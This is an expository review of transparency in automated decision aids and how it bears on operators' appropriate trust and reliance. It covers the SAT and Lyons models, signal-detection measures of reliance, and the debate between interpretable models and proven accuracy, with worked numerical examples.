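# Transparency in automated decision aids and its role in appropriate trust

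## What transparency, accuracy and appropriate trust mean

An automated decision aid gives a recommendation, prediction or warning to an operator, the person who works with the aid and is responsible for the outcome. The operator may accept or reject this advice. Some aids warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close, while others propose which uninhabited vehicle a military team should send on a mission. Since the advice is often good but seldom perfect, the operator has to act on it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Designers can help by raising the aid's accuracy, meaning how often its output is correct. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often call this reliability. Designers can also raise the aid's transparency, meaning how far it lets the operator see its goals, state, reasoning, limits and expected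 results.

A laboratory experiment illustrates the difference. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to choose between two uninhabited vehicles on each of 120 simulated missions. An aid called the Recommender labelled the vehicle it recommended Plan A and the other Plan B. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and ease of detection, the weight the mission gave to each, and hazards such as thunderstorms along the route. The experimenters made the Recommender correct on either 65% or 90% of missions. Separately, they showed either more or less of its calculation on the screen, which produced four versions of the aid.

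Both of their displays showed some reasoning. A sharper contrast, between a screen that shows the whole calculation and one that shows only the words "Plan A", illustrates that accuracy and transparency can vary independently. An aid that is right on 90% of missions and shows everything is accurate and transparent. If it leaves a thunderstorm out of the calculation, the storm's symbol is missing from the chart, and an operator who looks can see that. Without the chart, the aid is just as accurate, but the operator cannot tell which missions it gets wrong. If the aid is right on only 65% of missions but shows the chart, its advice is wrong about one time in three, and each time the screen shows where the calculation went wrong. Without the chart, an operator of this weaker aid gets a good deal of bad advice and no sign of which advice is bad.

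The two properties can still be related in practice. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report written for the US Department of Energy, observed that more intelligent systems had so far tended to be harder to understand. This pattern reflects how engineers have built systems, and the two concepts remain distinct.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example of this separation. In its thought experiment, a credit-scoring model sorts applicants into two classes and is right half the time. An explanation of the model reveals that it is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another. The explanation doesn't make the model more accurate. But if the groups are equal in size and the model is right for 90% of the first and 10% of the second,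 a loan officer who follows it for the first group and reverses it for the second will be right 90% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that when people speak of trusting a model to be correct, they need a way to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones, rather than a high average accuracy.

### Seeing into and seeing through

"Transparency" has two established and nearly opposite meanings in engineering. In the first, automation is transparent when the operator can work through it without noticing it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) illustrates this meaning with remote-controlled robots. If the link is fast, the feedback good and the display immersive, the operator handles distant objects as though no machine were in between. In the second meaning, automation is transparent when the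 interface shows the operator what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Appropriate trust in decision aids concerns transparency in the seeing-into sense. Seeing-through transparency is also a respectable design aim. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of grip and which few drivers would want to supervise. Seeing-through transparency suits functions that never need a human to step in, and the hidden flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of misjudging which functions those are. Skraaning and colleagues would prefer to call the seeing-into sense "apparency". The term dates from 1978 and would remove the ambiguity, but most writers have kept to "transparency".

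Explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make machine-learning models understandable, has added a narrower usage of "transparent". Some researchers in the field call a model transparent only if people can read its workings directly, as they can with a small decision tree. For models that nobody can read this way, such as deep neural networks, they speak of explanation after the fact, which requires a separate technique. Skraaning and colleagues count both direct reading and later explanation as ways of seeing into a system. An unexplained neural network looks a little like seeing-through transparency because its workings are out of sight, but its opacity is an unintended by-product of complexity.

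Even when transparency means seeing into a system, definitions differ. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment with a similar vehicle task, lists several. The US National Academies described transparency in 2022 as "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". Endsley and colleagues described it in 2003 as a system's "understandability and predictability". The SAT model sets out three levels of information that an automated agent should display: goals, then reasoning, then projected outcomes. Van de Merwe and colleagues treat transparency as a principle of interface design.

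The National Academies define transparency as an understanding the operator has achieved, while the SAT model and van de Merwe and colleagues define it as information disclosed on the screen. If transparency is understanding, an aid that shows all its reasoning to an operator who cannot follow it is not transparent, and no experiment could find that transparency fails to produce understanding. Defining transparency as disclosure leaves that question open and gives designers something they can set. However, two displays may then count as equally transparent even if one is much harder to read.

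### Error rates and confidence ratings

Authors disagree about whether a decision aid becomes more transparent when it displays its accuracy or confidence but none of its calculation. For example, the Recommender could carry the notice "correct on 75% of missions", or label each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident".

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that machine-learning researchers had come to treat explanation as the whole of transparency. An explanation gives reasons for a model's output, but someone who has read them may still be unable to judge whether the output is wrong or whether the model lacks the knowledge to do the task. A statement of uncertainty helps with both judgments. Some uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as errors from an imperfect medical test, and more data of the same kind will not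 reduce it. More data will help when the model is uncertain because it has seen too few similar cases. An operator who knew that an aid's low confidence was of this second kind would learn something about the limits of its training.

Bhatt and colleagues require a confidence figure to be calibrated, which means that about 85% of the cases in which the aid gives 85% should turn out as predicted. If the figures are off, they say, the model cannot count as transparent, because it gives false information about itself. Calibration in this sense is separate from accuracy. A diagnostic model that ignores the patient and always gives the disease's frequency in the population as the patient's risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the sick from the healthy.

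*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* treats confidence information as separate from transparency, at least for experimental purposes, although it acknowledges an overlap with the projected outcomes in the top level of the SAT model. A confidence rating describes the statistical uncertainty of the output and gives no insight into the aid's inner workings, and people are known to misjudge probabilities in particular ways. A rating can also accompany an aid whether it shows much or little of its reasoning. In the experiment, participants learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The paper also distinguishes confidence from uncertainty about the surroundings. A message that fog may affect a vehicle's speed concerns one input, and the operator must still work out how it affects the recommendation, whereas a confidence rating applies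 directly to the final advice.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, distinguishes performance information, which is about how well the system does, from process information, which is about how it arrives at its output. Operators must work out for themselves what process information implies about performance, and people differ in how well they can do this. A confidence rating spares them the effort but gives them no reasoning to check before they decide. Operators who see the results can still learn that such figures are wrong. In an experiment by Rechkemmer and colleagues, cited in the survey, users who received false reliability information soon disregarded it and relied on the reliability they observed. Because the two kinds of information have different strengths and weaknesses, it is sensible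 to keep them separate. Whether to group them under one heading is largely a matter of terminology, but an experiment that adds both at once cannot show which one caused an effect.

### Trust, reliance and the match between them

Most of this research uses the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a machine or another person. Trust matters only when the person is unsure whether the agent will help and has something to lose if it doesn't.

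Lee and See deliberately defined trust as an attitude. Other writers had defined it as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the state of being at risk that results from one's actions. Lee and See drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Reliance, which means acting on the system's output, is a behaviour, so it can depend on more than trust. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway to lighten a heavy workload. Defining trust as behaviour would confuse it with these other influences.

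Some researchers define trust more narrowly. Wischnewski and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, people rely on inanimate objects and trust only things they believe have intentions, because only the failure of such things feels like betrayal. Jacovi and colleagues likewise limit their theory to systems that users believe reason somewhat like a person. The distinction seldom matters to an operator deciding whether to accept Plan A, and Lee and See's broader definition is sufficient for that case.

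Misuse is relying on automation where it fails, and disuse is rejecting automation where it works. Parasuraman and Riley introduced both terms in 1997, and Lee and See later adopted them. Drivers misuse a navigation system when they follow it where it is plainly unsuitable. In Lee and See's example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Studies of decision aids use the terms more narrowly, for individual pieces of advice. Gegoff and colleagues, for example, define misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice.

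Lee and See attributed misuse and disuse partly to a mismatch between trust and what the automation can do. They described three aspects of the match.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capability overall. The term is also used for confidence figures, but here it applies to the person. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is called overtrust and may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is called distrust and may lead to disuse.

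Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If an aid's accuracy ranges from 50% to 95% depending on the task, but an operator's trust only moves between 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale, the resolution is poor, even if 6 or 7 is about right on average.

Specificity describes what an operator's trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts the Recommender's fuel estimates and doubts its detectability estimates because the system is better at estimating fuel. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, dropping when fog comes in and recovering when it lifts. With low temporal specificity, trust reflects only long-run changes in capability.

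An operator who knows that an aid is right 75% of the time has the information needed for good calibration. But to reject the 25 wrong recommendations out of 100, the operator's trust must vary from one recommendation to the next according to whether the aid is correct. An overall error rate doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, though a display of the aid's reasoning or a confidence rating for each case might help identify them.

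### Trust for the right reason

Jacovi and colleagues hold that an operator's trust must both match the aid's capability and be caused by the aid's trustworthiness. They call trust with this cause warranted.

Their example is a model with a polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts the model because it looks professional will often be right. But if someone ruined the model's predictions and left the interface as it was, the user's trust would not change. The test they propose is to change, at least in theory, the system's ability to do what the user trusts it to do, and see whether the trust changes too. A trustworthy system can therefore receive unwarranted trust. Nothing bad happens in such a case, but only because the user was lucky. Wischnewski and colleagues list reputation and a human-like appearance among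 the things that can raise trust without affecting how well a system works.

The causal condition matters for transparency because a detailed display may raise trust just by looking good. If adding a chart of the aid's reasoning raises trust equally whether the reasoning is sound or faulty, the added trust is unwarranted, no matter how much real information the chart contains.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two kinds of warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from observing the system's reasoning, as when a patient believes a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user must understand how the system actually reasons, and that reasoning must match what the user already considers sensible. A layperson may be able to read a small decision tree for a specialist task and still have no intrinsic trust in it, because they do not know what good reasoning in that field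 looks like. Extrinsic trust comes from observing the system's behaviour, as when a patient believes a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The user does not need to know how the system works, but must have grounds to think that its record comes from cases like those to come. A user who has such a record to go by may therefore trust an opaque aid appropriately, at least on the whole.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept the causal condition but object to how widely researchers apply the idea of matching trust to trustworthiness. Matching them requires that someone can determine whether the advice was correct, and that the decision problem does not change while the operator works on it. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An aid recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds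 no shelter from the rain, slips and is hurt. The aid was right about distance, so by the usual standard the reliance was appropriate, yet the hiker might have done better to wait or to ask a different question. Benk and Sokol grant that the standard works for well-defined problems in which the options and outcomes are known. Choosing between two vehicles on fixed criteria is such a problem, as are most of the tasks in this literature. The objection is strong for open-ended decisions, and it also applies to the measures described next, because they all require knowing which advice was right.

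### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it takes two proportions. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. An operator who accepts everything has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero, which is why neither number means much alone. (Gegoff and colleagues used a stricter hit: participants also had to identify whether the information behind the advice was accurate, so that accepting good advice for a bad reason did not count.)

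Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, recombines the two rates into one measure of discernment and one of inclination. It assumes that each piece of advice gives the operator some impression of how likely it is to be right. Correct advice produces stronger impressions on average than wrong advice, though the two overlap, and the operator accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a lean towards agreeing. Let H be the hit rate and F the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, which is one minus the correct rejection rate. Let z convert a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Then

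d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An example shows why both are needed. An aid gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 75 of them, the same accuracy as the aid in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Each case has two options, so rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right answer.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 70 | 60 |
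| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 10 | 20 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Advice accepted in all | 85 | 65 |
| Hit rate | 93% | 80% |
| Correct rejection rate | 40% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.25 | 1.68 |
| c | −0.88 | 0 |

For A, z(0.933) is 1.50 and z(0.60) is 0.25. For B, the two z values are 0.84 and −0.84. In each case, d′ is the first value minus the second, and c is minus half their sum.

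Both operators make 80 correct decisions, five more than they would by accepting all the aid's advice. A accepts most advice and catches fewer than half of the errors. B is better at telling right advice from wrong and has no bias toward accepting or rejecting it, but rejects 15 good recommendations. Their scores are equal only when the aid is right exactly 75% of the time. If its accuracy fell to 50% and both operators kept accepting good and bad advice at their current rates, A would be right in about 67 cases and B still in 80. If it rose to 90%, A would reach 88 and B would stay at 80, and both would do worse than the aid on its own.

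When advice is right three times in four and the two kinds of error are equally serious, an operator who wants to make the most correct decisions should lean towards agreeing, so A's negative c is not in itself a fault. On the theory's usual assumptions, the best value of c is the natural logarithm of 25/75 divided by d′, which is −0.88 for A. A already does as well as that d′ allows. B, who has a higher d′, could reach about 84 correct decisions by moving to a c of roughly −0.65. Where missing an error is much worse than refusing good advice, as it may be in medicine or aviation, the best threshold shifts back towards refusing.

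A trust questionnaire cannot show any of this. In the 2024 experiment, participants answered six questions about trust after each block of 100 missions. Their answers give a single score for 100 decisions, while appropriate reliance depends on which of the 100 recommendations the person accepted. A and B could both give the aid four out of five. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people may express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to. Comparing groups does not fully solve the problem. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common test of calibration checks whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, but people who rank the two correctly may still overrate both.

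Counting how often the operator agrees with the aid is no better a measure of appropriate trust. If 75 of an aid's 100 recommendations are correct, an operator who accepts 75 at random will accept about 56 of the correct ones and reject about 6 of the wrong ones. The operator's acceptance rate matches the aid's accuracy, but only 62 or 63 of the decisions are correct and d′ is zero.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

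Hit rates and correct rejection rates compare the advice with the operator's final answer, but leave out what the operator would have answered without the aid. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and grouped them into three views based on how they treat this unaided answer.

Ten of the studies follow the Traditional view, which leaves it out. Under this view, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and anything else is appropriate. The measures used for A and B fall under this view.

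Operator B's apparent skill at spotting bad advice may just be competence at the task. If B never looks at the aid and is right in 80% of all cases, B will still agree with the aid in 60 of the 75 cases where it is right and disagree in 20 of the 25 where it is wrong, which are exactly the figures in the table. Schemmer and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and proposed what Raees and Papangelis call the Appropriateness view, which another ten studies have adopted. The operator first answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Only cases where either the first answer or the advice is correct, but not both, are counted. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the operator switches to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the operator keeps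 the first answer. If B ignores the aid, B scores zero on the first measure and 100% on the second, which shows that B is not using the advice.

The Dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, appears in two of the studies. It concerns whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental, and has a name for each of the eight possible combinations.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
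|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
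| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

A person who abandons a wrong answer to follow correct advice shows appropriate reliance under the Traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the Dominance view, so results reported in these terms are not directly comparable across studies. The Appropriateness view also requires every participant to answer before seeing the advice. The two vehicle experiments did not collect these initial answers because the recommendation was on the screen from the start, as it would be in many workplaces.

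The second row of the table is especially important for research on transparency. Suppose a different operator, B, working alone, gets 40 right of the 75 cases where the aid is right and 10 of the 25 where it is wrong. When the aid displays its reasoning, B switches to the correct advice in 20 cases. In 10 others, B and the aid have made the same mistake, and B corrects it after seeing that the chart has no thunderstorm on it and realising that they had left the storm out too. The final figures are again 60 and 20. Under the Appropriateness view, the 20 switches count but the 10 corrected shared mistakes do not, although helping operators find their own errors is among the more valuable things a transparent display could do.

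## What theories and rules say an operator should be shown

A display can show a decision aid's past record, its inputs, its algorithm, its forecast and the use its designers intended. No operator can read all of this in the time most decisions allow, so human factors researchers have sorted the information into kinds and proposed which kinds an operator needs. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether an operator needs to see how an aid works once tests have shown that it is accurate.

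### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divided the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is how well the automation does its job. Process is how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. For the Recommender, the aid that chooses between two uninhabited vehicles, a record of 90% correct advice is performance information, the chart of its calculation is process information, and a note that the designers built it for short missions would be purpose information.

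The scheme comes from research on trust between people, where trust rests on the other person's ability, integrity and benevolence. Automation has no intentions, so benevolence does not carry over directly. Lee and See replace it with the designers' intentions, which an operator can consider only if someone has explained them.

Operators also infer one kind of information from another. Someone who has watched a long run of good recommendations may conclude that the algorithm is sound, and someone who understands the algorithm can estimate how it will perform in new conditions. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be more volatile than trust based on several. People don't acquire the three kinds in a fixed order. When Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of what an automated system was for, the operators began with high trust in its purpose, before they had much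 experience of its performance.

This theory's central claim is that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand completely and when situations arise that no procedure covers. It therefore assumes that operators will act on a partial understanding of the automation's process. An operator who could predict every output of an aid and tell whether each was right would face little uncertainty, and so would have little need for trust.

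The definition of process sets a more modest standard, which is that operators should know whether the algorithm suits the situation. An operator of the Recommender needs to know that it is supposed to allow for thunderstorms and whether it has done so this time, but does not need to be able to reproduce its weighting formula.

Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. People also kept relying on faulty automation if they had known about the fault beforehand. Operators can evidently work around a fault they understand, which suggests that knowing where a process fails may be more useful than knowing how it works in general.

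Lee and See add that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust. People judge a machine partly by its category or reputation, and by how they feel when it meets or violates their expectations. They seldom weigh evidence about it step by step. A display that takes careful analysis to understand may therefore have little effect on trust.

### The SAT model

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues, working mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, combined the three kinds of information with Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In that theory, a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The resulting SAT model specifies what an automated agent's display should provide to support each step.

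One of their examples is the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad towards a rally point. A soldier has to keep track of the robot while watching for threats, so its display uses icons the soldier can take in at a glance.

Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and trying to do. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), the robot's display shows its location, current goal and remaining resources, along with what it has detected nearby and what it has registered the soldiers as doing. If the screen shows the squad taking cover while it is marching, a soldier can spot the faulty input without understanding the algorithm.

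Level 2 covers the agent's reasons for its actions. The display names the main "motivator" behind the robot's current plan, such as saving time or resources. Early designs also used map icons to show constraints on the plan. A blue icon with a cell tower meant the robot lacked information about signal strength, a hazard icon marked rough ground where it might overheat, and a green eye marked places with a clear line of sight.

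Level 3 covers the agent's predictions. The display shows the robot's expected resource use and arrival time. Level 3 also includes uncertainty, which the display can show as auras around the icons.

The levels of the SAT model, the best-known model of transparency, do not build on one another as Endsley's do. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3), and would then decide without seeing any of the agent's reasoning.

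Chen and colleagues also do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because showing more about an unreliable agent should make people trust it less. They expect more information to take more effort to read, though an agent that calculates the likely outcomes saves the operator some work. The form of the information also matters. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but expressed as odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1.

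In practice, the levels are less distinct than they sound. The level 1 version of the robot's display included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which seems to belong to level 2. Skraaning and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across several displays based on the model, including some from the laboratory that created it. Two "level 2 displays" can therefore give operators different amounts of insight, and the evidence that the levels work as predicted is mixed.

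The 2018 paper extends the model to communication in both directions. For example, an agent's display might show that its plan satisfies three constraints, when the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. The operator can then tell the agent to drop it. Without the display, the operator might never have learned that this constraint was shaping the plan. Showing the agent's reasoning is useful here because the operator has information that the agent lacks, a condition that recurs in the arguments about opaque models below.

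### Lyons's model

Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, took a broader view in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013). The paper describes four "models", or areas of understanding, that a robotic system should convey to its user.

The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the general principles of its behaviour, including whether it may ever override a human order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. If the display shows that a search and rescue robot is checking a victim for signs of life, the user will understand why it has hovered in one place for several minutes. If the display showed that the robot was returning to base, the same hovering would suggest a malfunction.

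The analytical model covers how the robot reaches decisions. A user who knows that the robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensor data can take manual control if they learn that someone has compromised the sensors. The environment model covers the terrain, weather, threats and time limits the robot faces. If enemy fire forces it to fly higher, its users should learn that its sensors work less well at that height.

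Lyons added two models that concern the human. The teamwork model sets out which tasks belong to the person and which to the robot. The human state model covers what the robot has detected about the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. Both models matter most for machines that act alongside people or take over from them, and much less for an aid that only recommends a plan.

Lyons's most useful point for decision aids is that transparency can come from training as well as from the display. Operators can learn an aid's purpose and analytical principles in advance, because these rarely change from one decision to the next. The display can then focus on the task and the surroundings, which do change. Lyons warns that too much information, or an unintuitive display, may confuse and frustrate users. He also advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, since people who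 understand the system deeply might rely on it quite differently.

The SAT model has no separate category for training. Reasons on a SAT display explain the current plan, while Lyons's analytical model is lasting knowledge of how the system makes decisions. The Recommender's operator needs both. The chart shows which hazards entered the current calculation, but only someone who has learned that thunderstorms should be included will notice when they are missing. Both models list kinds of information but not how much of each is enough. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the early experiments and concluded that they had not settled how much is enough either.

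### Three depths of comprehension

Skraaning and colleagues directly addressed how much to show operators in a report for the US nuclear industry. Its engineers were developing computerised support systems that would diagnose faults and recommend actions to control-room crews, and had to decide how deeply the crews should understand the systems' logic. The report describes three possible depths of understanding.

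Operators with full comprehension have a deep functional understanding of how the automation works, and the report compares this automation to a glass box. With minimal comprehension, the automation is a black box that operates out of sight, as in seeing-through transparency.

Attainable comprehension lies between the two. The automation is opaque, but operators can develop a simplified rationale for its decisions. Skraaning and colleagues compare it to a translucent box, which lets people see something useful but limited. An industry that insisted on full comprehension might have to give up the most capable systems, which tend to be the hardest to understand, while its competitors adopted them. Showing operators everything about an advanced system would also almost certainly overload them.

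They found no existing method for designing translucent automation. As a starting point, they suggested familiar relationships, such as those between a rider and a horse or a hunter and a dog. A hunter can learn when to rely on a dog, and which conditions make it lose the scent, without knowing how its nose works.

Skraaning and colleagues say that the rationale in attainable comprehension should let operators justify the automation's decisions and build trust in them. The weakness of this aim is that a simplified rationale might build unwarranted trust when it misdescribes what the automation did. A rationale helps an operator reject bad advice only if it looks different from a rationale for good advice.

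### The case for proven accuracy

Some philosophers and doctors hold that an opaque aid need not come with a rationale if careful trials have shown that it works. They cite aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium, which doctors have used to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. A doctor's judgment about how age or other illnesses will alter a treatment's effect can also be as hard for others to inspect as a neural network.

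Relying on plausible explanations has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that this was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, although researchers usually have a plausible explanation of why each should work. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a good trial is better evidence than a good explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it will miss diagnoses that the better model would have made.

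People who take this view would restrict each system to the exact task researchers have tested it on, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and test it again as medical practice changes, rather than trust accuracy figures blindly.

Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was true in the data because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed intensive care would have put those patients in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

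Defenders of proven accuracy reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care. They say the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care, a different task that nobody had tested. They add that readable models also carry a risk, because staff who see that asthma lowers the score may mistake the association for a cause.

This reply is sound, but it depends on someone noticing that the task has changed, which is easier when the weight on asthma is visible. The comparison with aspirin is also limited, because the average effect found in a trial can justify adopting a drug or a decision aid but does not show an operator which recommendations to veto. Proven accuracy is therefore a good reason to install an aid and let it decide, but a weaker reason to install one and expect a person to catch its errors.

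### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that designers seldom have to choose between an accurate model and an interpretable one. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that people can use it or so that it fits what experts know about the domain. For structured data, such as age and number of previous convictions, this often means a model with few enough parts for a person to keep in mind at once.

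Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately.

Rudin also objects to the usual remedy for opacity, which is to explain a model with a second, simpler one that approximates it. The original would be unnecessary if the simpler model matched it perfectly. A simpler model that matches 90% of the time is wrong about the original in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

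An explanation model that closely matches a system's predictions may still give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But Rudin points out that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation can also be too incomplete to help. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. In one of Rudin's examples, the highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so the user can't tell from them which label is right.

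Rudin argues that a readable model would help judges see what a score leaves out and check the data behind it. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to factor it in themselves. Rudin suspects that many do not know this, and a readable model would let them see it. Judges could also catch data entry errors more easily. If each of 130 answers has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. A judge could check the two or three inputs of a short model against the file, but could hardly check 130.

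The accuracy of simple models depends on the problem. Deep neural networks have large advantages with images and language, and a model with three rules cannot read an X-ray. Rudin acknowledged this advantage in computer vision but thought designers could build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the first claim undermines the second, because if a great many models perform equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

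In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that noisier data lead to a larger share of models that perform about as well as the best one in their class. Complex models fit to noisy data do badly on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to a smaller class of simpler models, and a larger share of that class performs about equally well. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a single small decision tree matches the accuracy of black-box models on a credit dataset. The organisers of the competition that released the data had thought that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on it.

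Rudin accepts that this reasoning does not extend to problems with little noise, which is why complex networks dominate vision and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, but two people with identical records may behave differently after release from prison. For noisy tables of data, an operator can often have a readable model without losing accuracy, so there is little reason to accept an opaque one. The disagreement therefore mainly concerns images and text, where operators do have to choose between proven accuracy and insight, and where most explanations are the after-the-fact kind that Rudin distrusts.

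Whether medical systems must be explainable at all is still debated. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) examine the question in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. They note that an explanation's form depends on the data and the setting, and may be highlighted text or a table of the patient's measurements.

### When checking pays

The value of insight also depends on how often the aid is wrong. A calculation shows this for a two-option task like the one operators A and B faced earlier.

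Let r be the aid's accuracy, H the operator's hit rate and CR the operator's correct rejection rate. An operator who accepts everything is right in a proportion r of cases. An operator who checks each recommendation is right in a proportion

r·H + (1 − r)·CR

Checking gains (1 − r)·CR from the errors it catches and loses r·(1 − H) from the good advice it leads the operator to reject. It beats accepting everything when

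(1 − r)·CR > r·(1 − H)

which is the same as

r / (1 − r) < CR / (1 − H)

The left side of the last line is the odds that the aid is right. Operator A accepts 70 of 75 correct recommendations and rejects 10 of 25 wrong ones. The right side for A is the share of wrong recommendations rejected, 0.40, divided by the share of correct ones rejected, 0.067, which is 6. Checking helps A until the aid is right six times for every time it is wrong, an accuracy of about 86%. Operator B accepts 60 of the 75 and rejects 20 of the 25, so the ratio is 4 and checking helps only until the aid's accuracy reaches 80%.

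| Aid's accuracy | Correct decisions per 100 if the operator accepts everything | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| 75% | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 80 | 83 | 80 |
| 90% | 90 | 88 | 80 |
| 95% | 95 | 91 | 80 |

B is better than A at judging which advice is wrong, but B also rejects more good advice. As the aid improves, there is more good advice to reject and there are fewer errors to catch, so checking stops being useful at a lower level of aid accuracy for B than for A.

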